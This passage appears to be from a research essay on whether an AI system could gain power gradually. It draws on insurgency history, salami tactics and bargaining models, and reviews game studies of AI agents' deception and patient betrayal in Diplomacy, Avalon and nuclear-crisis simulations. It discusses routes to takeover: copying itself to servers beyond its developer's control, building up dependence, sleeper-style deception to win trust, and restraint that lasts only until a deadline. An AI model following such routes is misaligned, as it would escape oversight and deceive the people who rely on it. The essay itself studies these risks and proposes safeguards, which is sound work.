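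Democratic decline has become common. According to the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), 41 per cent of the world's people lived in countries that were becoming less democratic in 2025, up from 9 per cent in 2005. These countries make up nearly a quarter of all countries, but some of them have very large populations. Six of the ten countries newly on the institute's list are in Europe and North America. Democracy Without Borders reports the institute's estimate that 74 per cent of people now live in autocracies and 7 per cent in liberal democracies.

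Small steps can happen quickly, as in the institute's account of the United States. It describes a rapid concentration of power in the presidency. The institute's measure of how far the legislature constrains the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in more than 100 years, while its measures of elections stayed stable. The institute relies heavily on expert judgement, and some political scientists, including Andrew Little and Anne Meng, have argued that more objective indicators, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, show much less democratic decline around the world. The exact percentages are open to dispute, but individual cases such as Venezuela's don't depend on them.

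These cases come closest to winning by accumulation alone. But a president already commands the army, the police and the budget, and only has to remove the obstacles to using them. An AI system would also have to acquire the office. Early resistance matters here too. The political scientist Carolina Plescia stresses that the process becomes much harder to reverse once it has damaged the institutions, in *Democracy Report 2026*, an article about the V-Dem findings in the university magazine Rudolphina.

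### The cases side by side

| Case | What the challengers accumulated | What settled it | Did accumulation suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communists, 1930 | Small rural forces | Failed attacks on cities | No, they struck too early |
| Jiangxi base area, to 1934 | Land, taxes, recruits | Gradual encirclement by the government | No, they lost nearly everything |
| Chinese Communists, 1937–49 | Bases and a regular army | Conventional offensives | It prepared the decisive campaigns |
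| Shining Path, from 1980 | Rural control | Capture of its leader | No |
| Nepal's Maoists, 1996–2008 | Much of the countryside | Mass protests, a peace agreement and an election | For a share of power |
| East India Company, 1757–1858 | Revenue, allies, soldiers | Many wars and bargains | Nearly, with repeated use of force |
| Venezuela, from 1999 | Courts and other state bodies | The removal of the legislature's powers | It prepared an open seizure |
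| Poland, 2015–23 | Courts and state media | Defeat in an election | No, but some gains outlasted it |

No group in these cases started outside the state, gathered small gains and ended up in full control without using force. The Company and the elected leaders came closest. Unlike most insurgents, the Company had a profitable business and the backing of a European power, and the leaders already held office.

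### The campaigns that left no record

These cases are not a fair sample. Most are famous because the challengers won or came close. Databases have a similar problem because they can leave out campaigns that governments crushed early. Suppose 1,000 groups begin slow campaigns and governments crush 900 of them before 1,000 people have died in battle. If 40 of the remaining 100 win, a database with Lyall and Wilson's threshold would show a success rate of 40 per cent, when the true rate is 4 per cent. Lyall and Wilson admit that they must have missed some nineteenth-century insurgencies, especially where the government wiped out the rebels and their whole society. Including those would lower the rebels' success rate further.

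But slow campaigns that succeed peacefully are missing as well. A family that buys most of a town's land over three generations, or a contractor that a ministry can no longer replace, will not appear in a list of wars or coups. Nobody has compiled a comparable database of such cases, partly because it is hard to tell when one begins or who was trying to win. The record of violent campaigns probably makes slow strategies look more successful at war than they are, and offers little evidence of how often they succeed peacefully.

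### Which lessons apply to AI

An AI system could in principle be as patient as an insurgency, since it doesn't grow old like rebel leaders or get tired like their followers. But the median insurgency lasts ten years, and companies replace their models far sooner, so an AI system could wage a campaign of this length only if its successors shared its aims.

The comparison with AI holds better for dependence and administration. The rulers who relied on the Company's troops could not dismiss them without risking their thrones, and a bank or ministry that relies on an AI system may face a milder version of the same problem. The Communists' bases and the Company's tax offices gave them information and money, and gave ordinary people a reason to cooperate. Organisations are asking AI systems to do administrative work, so an AI system would not have to capture the office first, as Mao's guerrillas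 did.

An AI system would lack several of the conditions that helped insurgents. Peasants fed and hid Mao's soldiers, often because the Communists had lowered their rents. Many people like their chatbots, but few would risk prison to hide one. A guerrilla army can retreat into the mountains, while an AI system runs on hardware that somebody owns, powers and can usually find. It could find sanctuary by copying itself to servers that its developer doesn't control, and a foreign government might protect the copy, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario of competing AI systems. But that government would want the copy to serve the government's purposes and might abandon it if it didn't, and insurgents whose sponsors abandoned them usually lost.

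The Company is therefore a better model for AI than Mao's army. It entered by invitation, made itself useful and let the old rulers keep their titles. But it also relied on soldiers who obeyed it, and when many of them mutinied in 1857, it needed other soldiers to put down the mutiny. An AI system that ran a country's taxes, benefits and courts would keep control of them only as long as the people with weapons went along with it, so handing police and military command to AI systems deserves closer scrutiny than handing over any number of office jobs.

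## Whether people would notice and resist in time

A slow campaign gives defenders time to respond, and the Nationalists used that time well in Jiangxi. But people can resist a gradual loss of power only if they notice it, and they have to decide whether each small loss is worth a fight. Strategists studied that decision closely during the Cold War, when neither superpower wanted to start a nuclear war over a small loss such as a traffic lane into Berlin.

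### Slices too thin to fight over

Salami tactics mean taking a large prize in slices, each too small for the other side to fight over. *Salami Tactics* (2021), an article in the Texas National Security Review, traces the term to the late 1940s. The Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have beaten his rivals by getting them to abandon ever-larger parts of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami". The rivals gave up these parts themselves, much as companies hand work over to AI.

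The economist Thomas Schelling, in *Arms and Influence*, jokes that a child must have invented the method of advancing in small steps. A child who has been told not to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet in it. Then he stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before, and then he starts to wade. Soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

The parents' rule against going in the water fails because it doesn't define "in". Schelling thinks most commitments are vague in this way, since no country will start a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border. An opponent can test the limit with a small trespass, call it an accident if anyone objects, and treat it as a precedent if nobody does. A benefits office that requires a person to decide every case has the same problem. The official might read the whole file at first, later only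 the AI system's summary, and eventually only the cases the system flags, without anyone breaking the rule.

Salami tactics can fail, as they did in Cuba, where the Soviet Union built up its position for a long time before the United States reacted in 1962. Schelling suggests that defenders who can't enforce every detail should occasionally react when they don't have to, like someone who sets a few booby traps at random. If an office fully investigated one small change in ten, chosen at random, it would have an 88 per cent chance of examining at least one change in a series of twenty.

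Defenders can also apply slow pressure. In June 1945, French troops occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy and refused to leave. President Truman stopped supplying the French army until it withdrew, rather than attack an ally. This worked because the French depended completely on American supplies. People could put similar pressure on an AI system by limiting its computing power, as long as they did not depend on the system more than it depended on them.

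### Changes that are costly to undo

Each slice is usually a fait accompli, a change that one side makes without the other's consent. The other side must then accept the change or take on the burden of reversing it, and if it fights, it is the one that escalates. *Salami Tactics* cites a finding by the political scientist Dan Altman that since the First World War, states have been about nine times as likely to gain territory this way as by threats.

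Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, found that two thirds of these land grabs since 1918 targeted a grey area, such as an ambiguous border or an island between two countries. His later book covers 175 attempted conquests up to 2024. Large conquests have become rarer while small seizures have persisted, but miscalculated seizures started many of the wars since 1945, according to *Dan Altman* (2026), the Dickey Center's announcement of the book. Someone who takes a little at a time can therefore still misjudge what the other side will tolerate.

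When a ministry buys an AI system, the purchase may be a fait accompli for parliament if legislators learn about the system only after the ministry has dismissed the clerks who used to do the work. It is not one for the ministry, which agreed to the purchase. An AI system would present its owner with a fait accompli if it gave itself access that nobody had approved. It is less clear whether using access that nobody has clearly granted or refused would count.

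*Salami Tactics* uses game theory to identify five conditions that make such tactics attractive: retaliation is burdensome, the change is hard to reverse, making the change takes little effort, the defender doesn't expect further demands, and the taker expects further gains. The article finds these conditions in the American annexation of Florida in the 1810s and in Russia's moves against Georgia and Ukraine about 200 years later.

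The first four conditions fit a useful AI system in an office rather well. Switching it off would hurt the office, the old staff have left, the office gives up almost nothing by granting another permission, and few managers think of software as a rival. Rival states, by contrast, tend to overestimate each other's ambitions, which keeps them alert. The fifth condition depends on whether the system wants anything, and the positional and no-planner views disagree about that.

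### When yielding makes sense

Invented numbers can illustrate why a sensible defender might give up the first slice of control. The defender starts with all the control, valued at 1, and its chance of winning a fight equals the share it still holds. The winner gets everything, but fighting subtracts 0.10 from the defender's result whether it wins or loses. The taker demands 0.05 at a time.

A defender that treats each slice as the last will yield any slice smaller than 0.10, because it would lose more by fighting than by giving up the slice. A taker can therefore get everything in twenty slices of 0.05. The defender compares its losses correctly each time, but wrongly assumes that the taker has finished.

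Now suppose the defender looks ahead and can still fight after seeing whether the taker continues. Fighting at the first slice is worth 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. If the defender yields and the taker stops, the defender keeps 0.95. If the taker comes back, the defender can fight with a 95 per cent chance of winning, which is worth 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. Compared with fighting at once, waiting gains 0.05 if the taker stops and loses 0.05 if it continues, so the defender should yield unless it thinks the taker is more likely than not to continue.

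Yielding also lets the defender learn how likely the taker is to continue. Suppose the defender thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the taker will never stop, and a 90 per cent chance that it is an opportunist with a 25 per cent chance of returning after each slice. The chance of a second slice is then 32.5 per cent, so the defender yields the first. If the second slice comes, the chance of a third rises to 48 per cent, and the defender only just prefers to yield again. If the third comes, the chance of a fourth is 73 per cent, so the defender fights. By then it has lost 0.10 by waiting, and its position is worth 0.80.

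The defender loses this little by waiting only if its strength declines smoothly. Suppose instead that its chance of winning drops to zero once it has lost 0.30, perhaps because the taker then controls its communications, and that a taker who goes past this point will take everything.

| Slice demanded | Share held before it | Fight now | Yield, and the taker stops | Yield, and the taker continues |
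|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Fifth | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Sixth | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0 |

The sixth slice is no bigger than the others, but the defender should yield it only if the defender estimates the chance of a seventh at below about 7 per cent. For the first five slices, the limit was 50 per cent. If the defender doesn't know which slice will cause the collapse, it has to be careful earlier. Even a 20 per cent chance that the second slice is the fatal one lowers the limit for that slice from 50 to 19 per cent.

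This example has one defender, whereas many organisations would share the losses from AI. If a slice of 0.05 were spread evenly over 20 ministries, each would lose 0.0025. A ministry that had to bear the whole burden of resisting would give in, even if all 20 together would have been wise to resist.

### Fearon's model of bargaining over power

The defender in the example fights once it expects the taker to continue. Fearon (1996) argues in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* that a more careful taker could avoid the fight. In this model, two states divide territory each year, and each state's territory determines its chance of winning a war the next year. One state makes a demand, and the other accepts it or fights. Both know everything about the situation, including that the demands will continue.

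If the chance of winning equals the share of territory held, the taker gains the following slice each year:

slice = *c* × (1 − δ)²

Here *c* is the damage a war would do to the defender, and δ is how much next year counts compared with this year. Suppose holding everything for a year is worth 1, δ is 0.9 and *c* is 1. Holding everything forever is then worth 10, so the damage is a tenth of the total, as in the example above. The slice is 1 × 0.1² = 0.01, and the taker gets everything after about a century without a war.

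The defender yields because doing so postpones the war. If war would mean a loss of 1, delaying it by a year reduces the present value of that loss by 0.1. Giving up 0.01 of the territory forever is also a loss of 0.1 in present value, so the defender has no reason to prefer fighting this year. The next year it faces the same choice.

Looking ahead makes the defender resist more but doesn't save it. If territory had no effect on military strength, the taker could demand 0.10 at once and would get nothing more after that. Because territory does affect strength, the defender refuses such a large demand but gives up the same 0.10 over ten years, and then the demands continue.

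The discussion of Go left open whether a lead grows or shrinks. In Fearon's model this depends on how sharply the chance of winning changes with the share held. With the same costs as before, and equal chances when each side holds half, the results are:

| How fast the chance of winning changes | Long-run result |
|---|---|
| Half as fast as the share held | The taker ends up with 70%, even if it starts with almost nothing |
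| As fast as the share held | The taker gains one percentage point a year until it has everything |
| Twice as fast as the share held | A taker that starts below 40% ends up with 10%, and one that starts above 40% takes everything |

People start with nearly all the power, so they are safest in the last case, where their head start helps them stay ahead. They are worse off in the first, where even a tiny opponent has a 25 per cent chance of winning a fight and people have to keep making concessions to avoid one. An AI system that could do enormous damage from a minor position, such as one with Sotala's "major strategic advantage", would put people in that situation. In this model, such a system is harder to contain than one that must first gain a large share of power, which is the usual worry about AI.

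Fearon also explains when the defender should refuse to give up anything. Some territory, such as the far bank of a river or the Golan Heights, gives whoever takes it a sudden jump in strength. If the taker would rather fight than accept the present division, war can follow even though both sides would prefer a deal in which the taker got a little more and then stopped. The taker can't credibly promise to stop, because after the jump it will be strong enough to demand more. Powell (2006) argues that the same mechanism underlies preventive wars, in which a state attacks a rival before the rival grows too strong.

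An AI system would have even more trouble making such a promise, since its developer might retrain it or replace it with a successor with other aims. People should therefore decide in advance which powers would bring a jump in AI's power and refuse to hand those over, however small the first request looks. Likely candidates are command of the police and armed forces, control over the training of new models, and control of the systems that monitor AI. For ordinary office work, it can be reasonable to hand over control and watch what happens.

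In Fearon's model both states can see exactly who holds what. People would have to find that out.

### Why gradual losses are hard to see

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives three reasons why people overlook harm that builds up slowly. Such harm has no dramatic moment to attract attention. Its cause is hard to establish, because when a person becomes lonelier while using a chatbot, the chatbot use may be causing the loneliness, resulting from it, or both. It is also hard to measure, since a tester can score one answer in seconds but would have to follow people for months to see how their judgement changed.

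Li and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Every reply may be kind and reasonable, yet over many conversations the assistant may make it harder for the user to consider any other explanation. A safety test that evaluated each reply separately would pass all of them. Li and colleagues call this blind spot "trajectory neglect".

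Long use of an AI system isn't necessarily harmful. Advice is supposed to change what people do, and some studies found that people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion. To show harm, an evaluator has to say in advance what would count as harm and then check whether it happened. A claim that officials are losing power to an AI system has to be tested in the same way.

### Taxes and hamlet scores

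The political scientist Bernard Fall flew into Hanoi in May 1953 (Moir, 2017, *Bernard Fall and Vietnamese Revolutionary Warfare in Indochina*). The French army was fighting the Communist-led Viet Minh, and its maps showed most of the Red River delta under French control. In *The Theory and Practice of Insurgency and Counterinsurgency* (1965), Fall describes checking the maps against tax records and finding that most villages in the delta had stopped paying taxes to the government. He found much the same pattern in where the government had been able to post schoolteachers. He concluded that the Communists were running about 70 per cent of the delta behind the French lines.

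Time magazine similarly reported that in the area the French held "securely", the Vietnamese government completely controlled only one in five of the 4,400 villages, and some 40,000 guerrillas were living inside the French defences. French soldiers could keep defeating the guerrillas in battle without getting the villages back. In a passage that the blog Isegoria reproduces, Fall says that guerrillas fight mainly to establish "a competitive system of control over the population", and that killing soldiers is a minor part of their fight.

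Tax figures were a good measure because they weren't collected to show how the war was going, so nobody had a reason to make them look better. They also recorded what villagers did rather than what they told visiting officers. But they measured power rather than loyalty, since many villagers paid the guerrillas out of fear. A village might also stop paying the government because the war had ruined its harvest, so the second check against the teachers mattered.

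In 1967 the United States launched the Hamlet Evaluation System, a database with monthly surveys. American advisers rated every hamlet in their districts on military, political, economic and social criteria, and a computer in Saigon compiled the results. *Computing Counterinsurgency* (Feichtinger, 2022) describes the system as highly controversial even then.

In *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968) tested the ratings against the judgements of villagers, hamlet chiefs and outside analysts. They found no evidence that advisers were inflating their scores. The ratings were reasonably reliable for trends in security across a district, but less so for economic and social development, and some were questionable for single hamlets. Advisers who knew Vietnamese tended to give more reliable ratings. They recommended judging advisers by their candour and accuracy, because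 an adviser whose career depended on progress would have a reason to report it.

Pool and colleagues said they had tested reliability (whether different observers agreed) and not validity (whether they were right), and observers can agree on a mistake. Towards the end of the war, South Vietnamese inspectors visited villages undercover and asked people about taxes, the draft and corruption. *Implementing the Village System* reports that the inspectors often heard a great deal of criticism of the government beneath the "surface calm".

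A later version of the system combined the answers to 169 questions into a score from 1 to 5, then rounded it to a whole number. Air Force planners saw only the rounded score. Naked Capitalism's *More Bombs, More Shells, More Napalm* (2016) quotes research showing that hamlets whose scores had only just been rounded down were substantially more likely to be bombed than nearly identical hamlets whose scores had been rounded up.

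Rounding also hides salami tactics. A hamlet's score could have fallen from 3.4 to 2.6, a fifth of the scale, and planners would still have seen a 3. AI companies' capability thresholds have a similar weakness if a company publishes only whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the public can't see how quickly models are approaching it.

### Equivalents for AI

To apply Fall's method to AI, an investigator would look for records that organisations already keep for other reasons. Payroll and training records would show whether a ministry still hires and trains people to do the work, much as teacher postings showed where the government still functioned. Access logs would show who can change a payment. Appeal files would show whose decision took effect the last time an official and the AI system disagreed. A survey asking managers whether they felt in control would be closer to the hamlet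 scores.

These records would help to distinguish between use, dependence and loss of the power to withdraw, which adoption figures tend to mix together. Use is how much of the work an AI system does, and dependence is how much worse the work would go without it. An organisation has lost the power to withdraw when the people in charge can no longer stop using the system without unacceptable consequences. Judging by the Go model, an organisation may use AI heavily and still have this power.

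Anthropic reports some of the highest figures for AI use. Its model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026). Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, and engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it. An engineer who once needed ten minutes to read a day's code would now need seven and a half hours, so engineers probably rely on summaries, tests and other AI systems for much of the checking. This suggests dependence on AI, but output figures alone can't establish it.

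In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. This comes closer to measuring power, because whoever leads a piece of work makes many of the decisions, but people still supervised the work. The estimate also relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which is a little like the advisers rating their own districts. An outside check like Pool and colleagues' would make the estimate more convincing.

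Personal agents are bringing the same kind of access into households. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026). On 2 December, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's rival agent, Muse, within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026). A user might connect a calendar first, then email, then a bank account, and each step would seem small. However, the Muse total includes people who tried the agent once, and users who regret connecting an account can normally disconnect it.

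*Who's in Charge?* (2026), the study of chatbot use mentioned earlier, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs of disempowerment, meaning exchanges that could distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's values or lead the user to act against them. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they were more common when people talked about relationships and other personal matters. In some, users appeared to send messages to partners or relatives exactly as Claude had written them.

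The rate rose over time, and users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. This is evidence against the view that people will notice and object. However, the study measured only the potential for harm, because transcripts don't show what users did next or whether they could have managed without the chatbot.

Evidence of dependence has to come from people working without AI after they have become used to it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI system that points out possible growths. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before the change and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients might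 explain part of the fall.

Skills may also fail to develop in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The experiment was small and covered a single task, but if the result holds more widely, a company whose new engineers learn this way will have fewer people who can check the code its AI system writes.

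| Evidence | Use | Dependence | Loss of the power to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's share of Anthropic's code | Very high | Likely, not measured | Not tested |
| Claude's share of research leadership | Rising fast | Unclear | Not tested |
| Personal agents | Millions of accounts | Unclear | Unlikely so far |
| Conversations with Claude | High | Some signs | Not tested |
| Colonoscopies in Poland | Routine at four centres | Some, if AI caused the fall | No, doctors still worked without it |

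None of this shows that people have lost the power to withdraw. The training pauses of 2026 suggest that a leading developer still has it for some of its work, at least for a week or two. The figures fit the early part of the positional or no-planner view, but they also fit what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect of a useful technology that people still control.

Better evidence will become harder to get. Budzyń and colleagues could measure the doctors' unaided performance only because the centres still did some examinations without AI. An organisation that uses AI for all its work loses the comparison that would have shown how dependent it had become, so it should keep a small part of the work free of AI from the start.

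## What game-playing agents show about deception and patient play

A slow campaign for power would take patience and probably some deception. Games are convenient for studying both because researchers can record every move and message, and sometimes an agent's private plans. But a lie in a game can mean different things, since the agent may have planned it over many turns or improvised it, and may have used it to build up a position or to carry out a single betrayal. The rules or the prompt may also have encouraged it.

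### Cicero in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players lead the European powers on the eve of the First World War. They negotiate in private, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. They then write down their orders and reveal them all at once. The board has 34 supply centres, each supporting one army or fleet, and a player wins by controlling 18. Territory therefore helps a player take more territory, unlike in Go. The other players can unite against whoever is ahead.

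Meta's Cicero (2022) combined a planning program with a language model. The planner predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's. The language model then wrote messages that fitted Cicero's moves and the moves the plan called for from its partner. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of players who had played more than one game.

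Meta's researchers said they had trained Cicero to be largely honest. By their account, its messages reflected its plans at the time, so it could make a sincere promise to an ally and break it after finding a better move. In *AI Deception*, a 2024 survey, Peter Park and colleagues used Meta's own game records to dispute this. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to trick England. It then promised to help England defend the North Sea, and told Germany that the attack could go ahead. A change of mind can't explain the promise, because Cicero had already made the plan with Germany. The deception was planned, but it prepared a single betrayal in a game whose rules allow betrayal.

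Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 more games, with two to four people in each and copies of Cicero in the other seats. Cicero won 20, but this overstates its lead, because the copies held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. Supply centres are a better measure. As Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 centres and people with 1.0, while as Italy the two were almost level.

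Cicero broke a specific promise to a person in 0.76 per cent of its messages, and people broke one to each other in 1.5 per cent of theirs. These figures are rough because only about half the cases the automatic detector flagged were real. The detector also compared individual moves with individual messages, so it missed betrayals of a general alliance and schemes that took a long conversation to set up. It might well have missed the trick on England, so Cicero's low rate of broken promises is compatible with what Park and colleagues describe.

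Like AlphaGo, Cicero beat people mainly by judging the position better, and it was stronger at tactics than at persuasion. When it tried to change a person's orders, it succeeded 11 per cent of the time, about half as often as people did with each other. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, the most useful form of communication gained a player only 0.2 supply centres, with a margin of error that included zero, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Cicero's language model was tiny by current standards, so we can't infer much about newer models from its weakness at persuasion.

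Another Meta program, Diplodocus, played the version of Diplomacy without messages. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports what expert players learned from it. As Germany, Diplodocus committed so fully to one alliance that an expert still finds the opening "uncomfortably committal". Its moves made its intentions obvious, which gave the preferred ally a reason to cooperate. Patient play therefore doesn't have to be deceptive, even in a game famous for betrayal.

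### Language models as diplomats

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) showed in *Democratizing Diplomacy* that general-purpose language models can play full Diplomacy without special training. Each model they ranked played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model. To measure deception, they had GPT-4o pick out the promises that four of the models made in eight games each and check them against the next set of orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35 per cent of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51 per cent, with Qwen3 and Mistral Small in between.

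Many of these broken promises may have been mistakes. The models broke between 66 and 76 per cent of their promises to support another player's unit, but only 10 to 30 per cent of their promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models keep the promises that require the least sacrifice, but they also found that models rarely used support orders and often got them wrong, and their method counted a failure to act as a broken promise. They also credit the models with sophisticated timing of betrayals, but comparing promises with the next orders can't show how long a model had been planning to break them.

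The results on territory are more useful for the positional view. As a player gained supply centres, its relations with the others usually got worse, as one would expect if gradual gains provoke resistance. OpenAI's o3, the top scorer, was unusual in building a large army while staying on good terms with its neighbours. Those friendships may have held it back. It beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points in games without messages but by only 0.65 in games with them, and Duffy and colleagues suspected that it was reluctant to take territory from its allies.

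The models' aggression also depended heavily on the prompt. Devstral-Small won three of ten games with the basic instructions and nine of ten with a prompt that demanded constant attack and described its units as "conquistadors, not castle guards". *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) likewise notes that prompts can turn cooperative negotiators into adversarial ones without retraining.

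### Lies planned within a round

A Diplomacy record doesn't show whether a model intended to keep a promise when making it. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by having each agent write a private plan, make a public announcement and then act. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in six games from economics, with five agents playing ten rounds in each run. They collected about 126,000 observations, one per agent per round.

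In the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive meal. When all five agents were copies of GPT-5.2, they broke their announcements 96.7 per cent of the time. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, more than 90 per cent of the breaks already appeared in the agents' private plans. The agents had therefore planned to mislead the others, but only a step or two ahead within the same round. The planning step also required agents to state an intended action and an announcement separately, which comes close to suggesting that the two could differ. A written plan also may not reflect how a model reached its decision.

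No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude broke none of its announcements in one game and 62 per cent in another, while Llama broke between 10 and 99 per cent, depending on the game. Some false announcements hurt no one. In the Diner's Dilemma, the Llama agents usually announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which left all of them better off than the GPT agents. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of that game, but only 6 per cent in the second, after it had seen the results. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player must make a sacrifice or everyone loses, GPT-5.2 broke 10 per cent of its announcements at first and more than 30 per cent by the fifth round. Only 4.5 per cent of its broken announcements in this game matched a private plan to mislead, so most seem to have been improvised.

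Some experiments explicitly allow players to break their word. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), the models play rival nations and are told that messages "are not binding commitments" and that a player may do something other than what it said. A model that breaks its word in this game is therefore acting within the rules.

### Hidden roles and sleeper agents

In the video game Among Us, one or more secret impostors try to kill the other players, and everyone meets to discuss whom to throw out. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analysed 1,100 games between language-model agents, which produced more than a million tokens of discussion. Impostors mostly gave evasive answers and seldom told outright lies. They became more deceptive when other players pressured them, which suggests they were improvising, and deception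 rarely helped them win.

*Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) offers the best evidence of patient deception, from experiments with the game Avalon. In Avalon, a loyal majority tries to complete three of five missions, and a hidden minority tries to sabotage them. Because sabotaging the first mission draws immediate suspicion, a saboteur may help it succeed in the hope of being chosen for later missions, where sabotage is more useful to the minority. Human players call such a saboteur a "sleeper agent".

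Ellawela ran 188 games with copies of GPT-5.1. In 18 of them, he varied how much the model reasoned before each decision. Saboteurs let early missions succeed in none of the six games with low reasoning effort, five of the six with medium effort and four of the six with high effort. In the other five-player games, all with low effort, they did so in 27 of 76. More reasoning seems to help a model wait, though 12 games at the higher settings are too few to be sure. In one game, a saboteur let two missions succeed before sabotaging one.

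The deception lasted several turns and won trust that the saboteur could use later, so it is closer to the positional view than a broken promise in Diplomacy is. But the wait was short because the loyal side needs only three successful missions. Saboteurs can let only two succeed, unless they hope to win by identifying a special player called Merlin at the end. The role also requires deception, and the model may have learned the sleeper strategy from human players' descriptions of it.

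The agents in most of these games also remembered earlier ones. In a series of 50 games, the two players with the best reputations after game 20 joined 46 per cent more missions in the remaining games than the two with the worst. An AI system that worked for the same organisation for years could benefit from a good record in the same way. However, the game revealed everyone's role at the end of each round of play, so agents could learn how a player behaved when lying. An organisation would not normally get this information about an AI system with hidden aims.

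*Game Arena* (2026) includes a similar game, Werewolf, for eight players. The game's instructions put the team's victory ahead of the player's own survival, so a werewolf who confessed would disobey them.

### Trust and escalation in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, publicly signalled its own intentions and privately chose an action. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne counted a signal as honest if the action was close to it on a numerical scale that the models couldn't see. GPT-5.2's signals were honest on 75 per cent of turns, Claude's on 72 and Gemini's on 50.

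Payne thinks Claude deliberately built up trust and then exploited it. Its signals matched 84 per cent of its low-level actions, but 70 per cent of its mid-level actions and 60 per cent of its high-level ones were more aggressive than it had announced. This pattern can arise without any such plan. If a player sends a mild signal 80 per cent of the time, whatever it is about to do, its signals will match 80 per cent of its mild actions, and at least 80 per cent of its stronger actions will be more aggressive than it signalled. In Payne's main example, Claude announced that it would move nuclear weapons forward and instead threatened the enemy's cities. It explained that its position was "catastrophic", which sounds more like a reaction to losing than the end of a long deception.

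Payne's account of GPT-5.2 has a similar difficulty. In one game, the model showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a nuclear campaign just before the deadline. Payne writes that it exploited its reputation for restraint, but leaves open whether this was intentional. On the final turn, however, GPT-5.2 signalled the nuclear campaign it chose, and a random accident built into the game turned this into all-out war. Its opponent was surprised because it had judged GPT-5.2 by its past behaviour. Players saw each other's signals only on the following turn, so a false signal could damage or improve a reputation but couldn't hide the move it accompanied.

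The rules and prompts encouraged aggression. The side that escalated further gained territory, so a restrained player steadily lost it. One of the two leaders was described in his profile as "cunning" and "unpredictable", and some scenarios included warnings that the chance to act might not come again or that defeat would destroy the regime. None of the models chose any of the eight available concessions. Payne describes the deception as spontaneous because nobody had told the models to lie, but the game gave them separate places to state an intention and to choose an action.

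The most useful finding for the dispute over takeover is that GPT-5.2 played more aggressively when games had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight with a deadline, where it became far more willing to use nuclear weapons. The scenarios with deadlines were also more frightening, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Still, the earlier calculation about when to strike predicts this result, because waiting is worth nothing when there is no next turn. An AI system that expected its developer to replace it next week would also face a deadline. Evaluators who tested it only in open-ended situations could mistake its restraint for a settled preference.

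One game shows the opposite danger. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while one side slowly lost territory throughout. The losing side kept looking for ways to avoid a wider war, much like the defender who gives up one slice at a time.

### Games of territory and hidden pieces

In Civilization VI, players develop cities, science, trade and armies over games that can last more than 300 turns, and early decisions limit later ones. In *CivBench*, Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) ran 23 full games with agents from four model families against the game's built-in opponents. The agents won three, all through scientific progress rather than conquest. The study did not measure deception.

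The agents had trouble following their own plans. They carried out between 48 and 66 per cent of their stated commitments within ten turns, with half credit for partial success. At those rates, an agent with one attempt at each step would have only a 3 to 12 per cent chance of finishing a five-step plan. A real agent could try again, and some of the abandoned plans may have been bad. The agents also checked how close each player was to victory only every 30 to 75 turns, though their instructions recommended every 20. In eight of the 20 defeats they could have seen coming, they hadn't checked in the last 20 turns.

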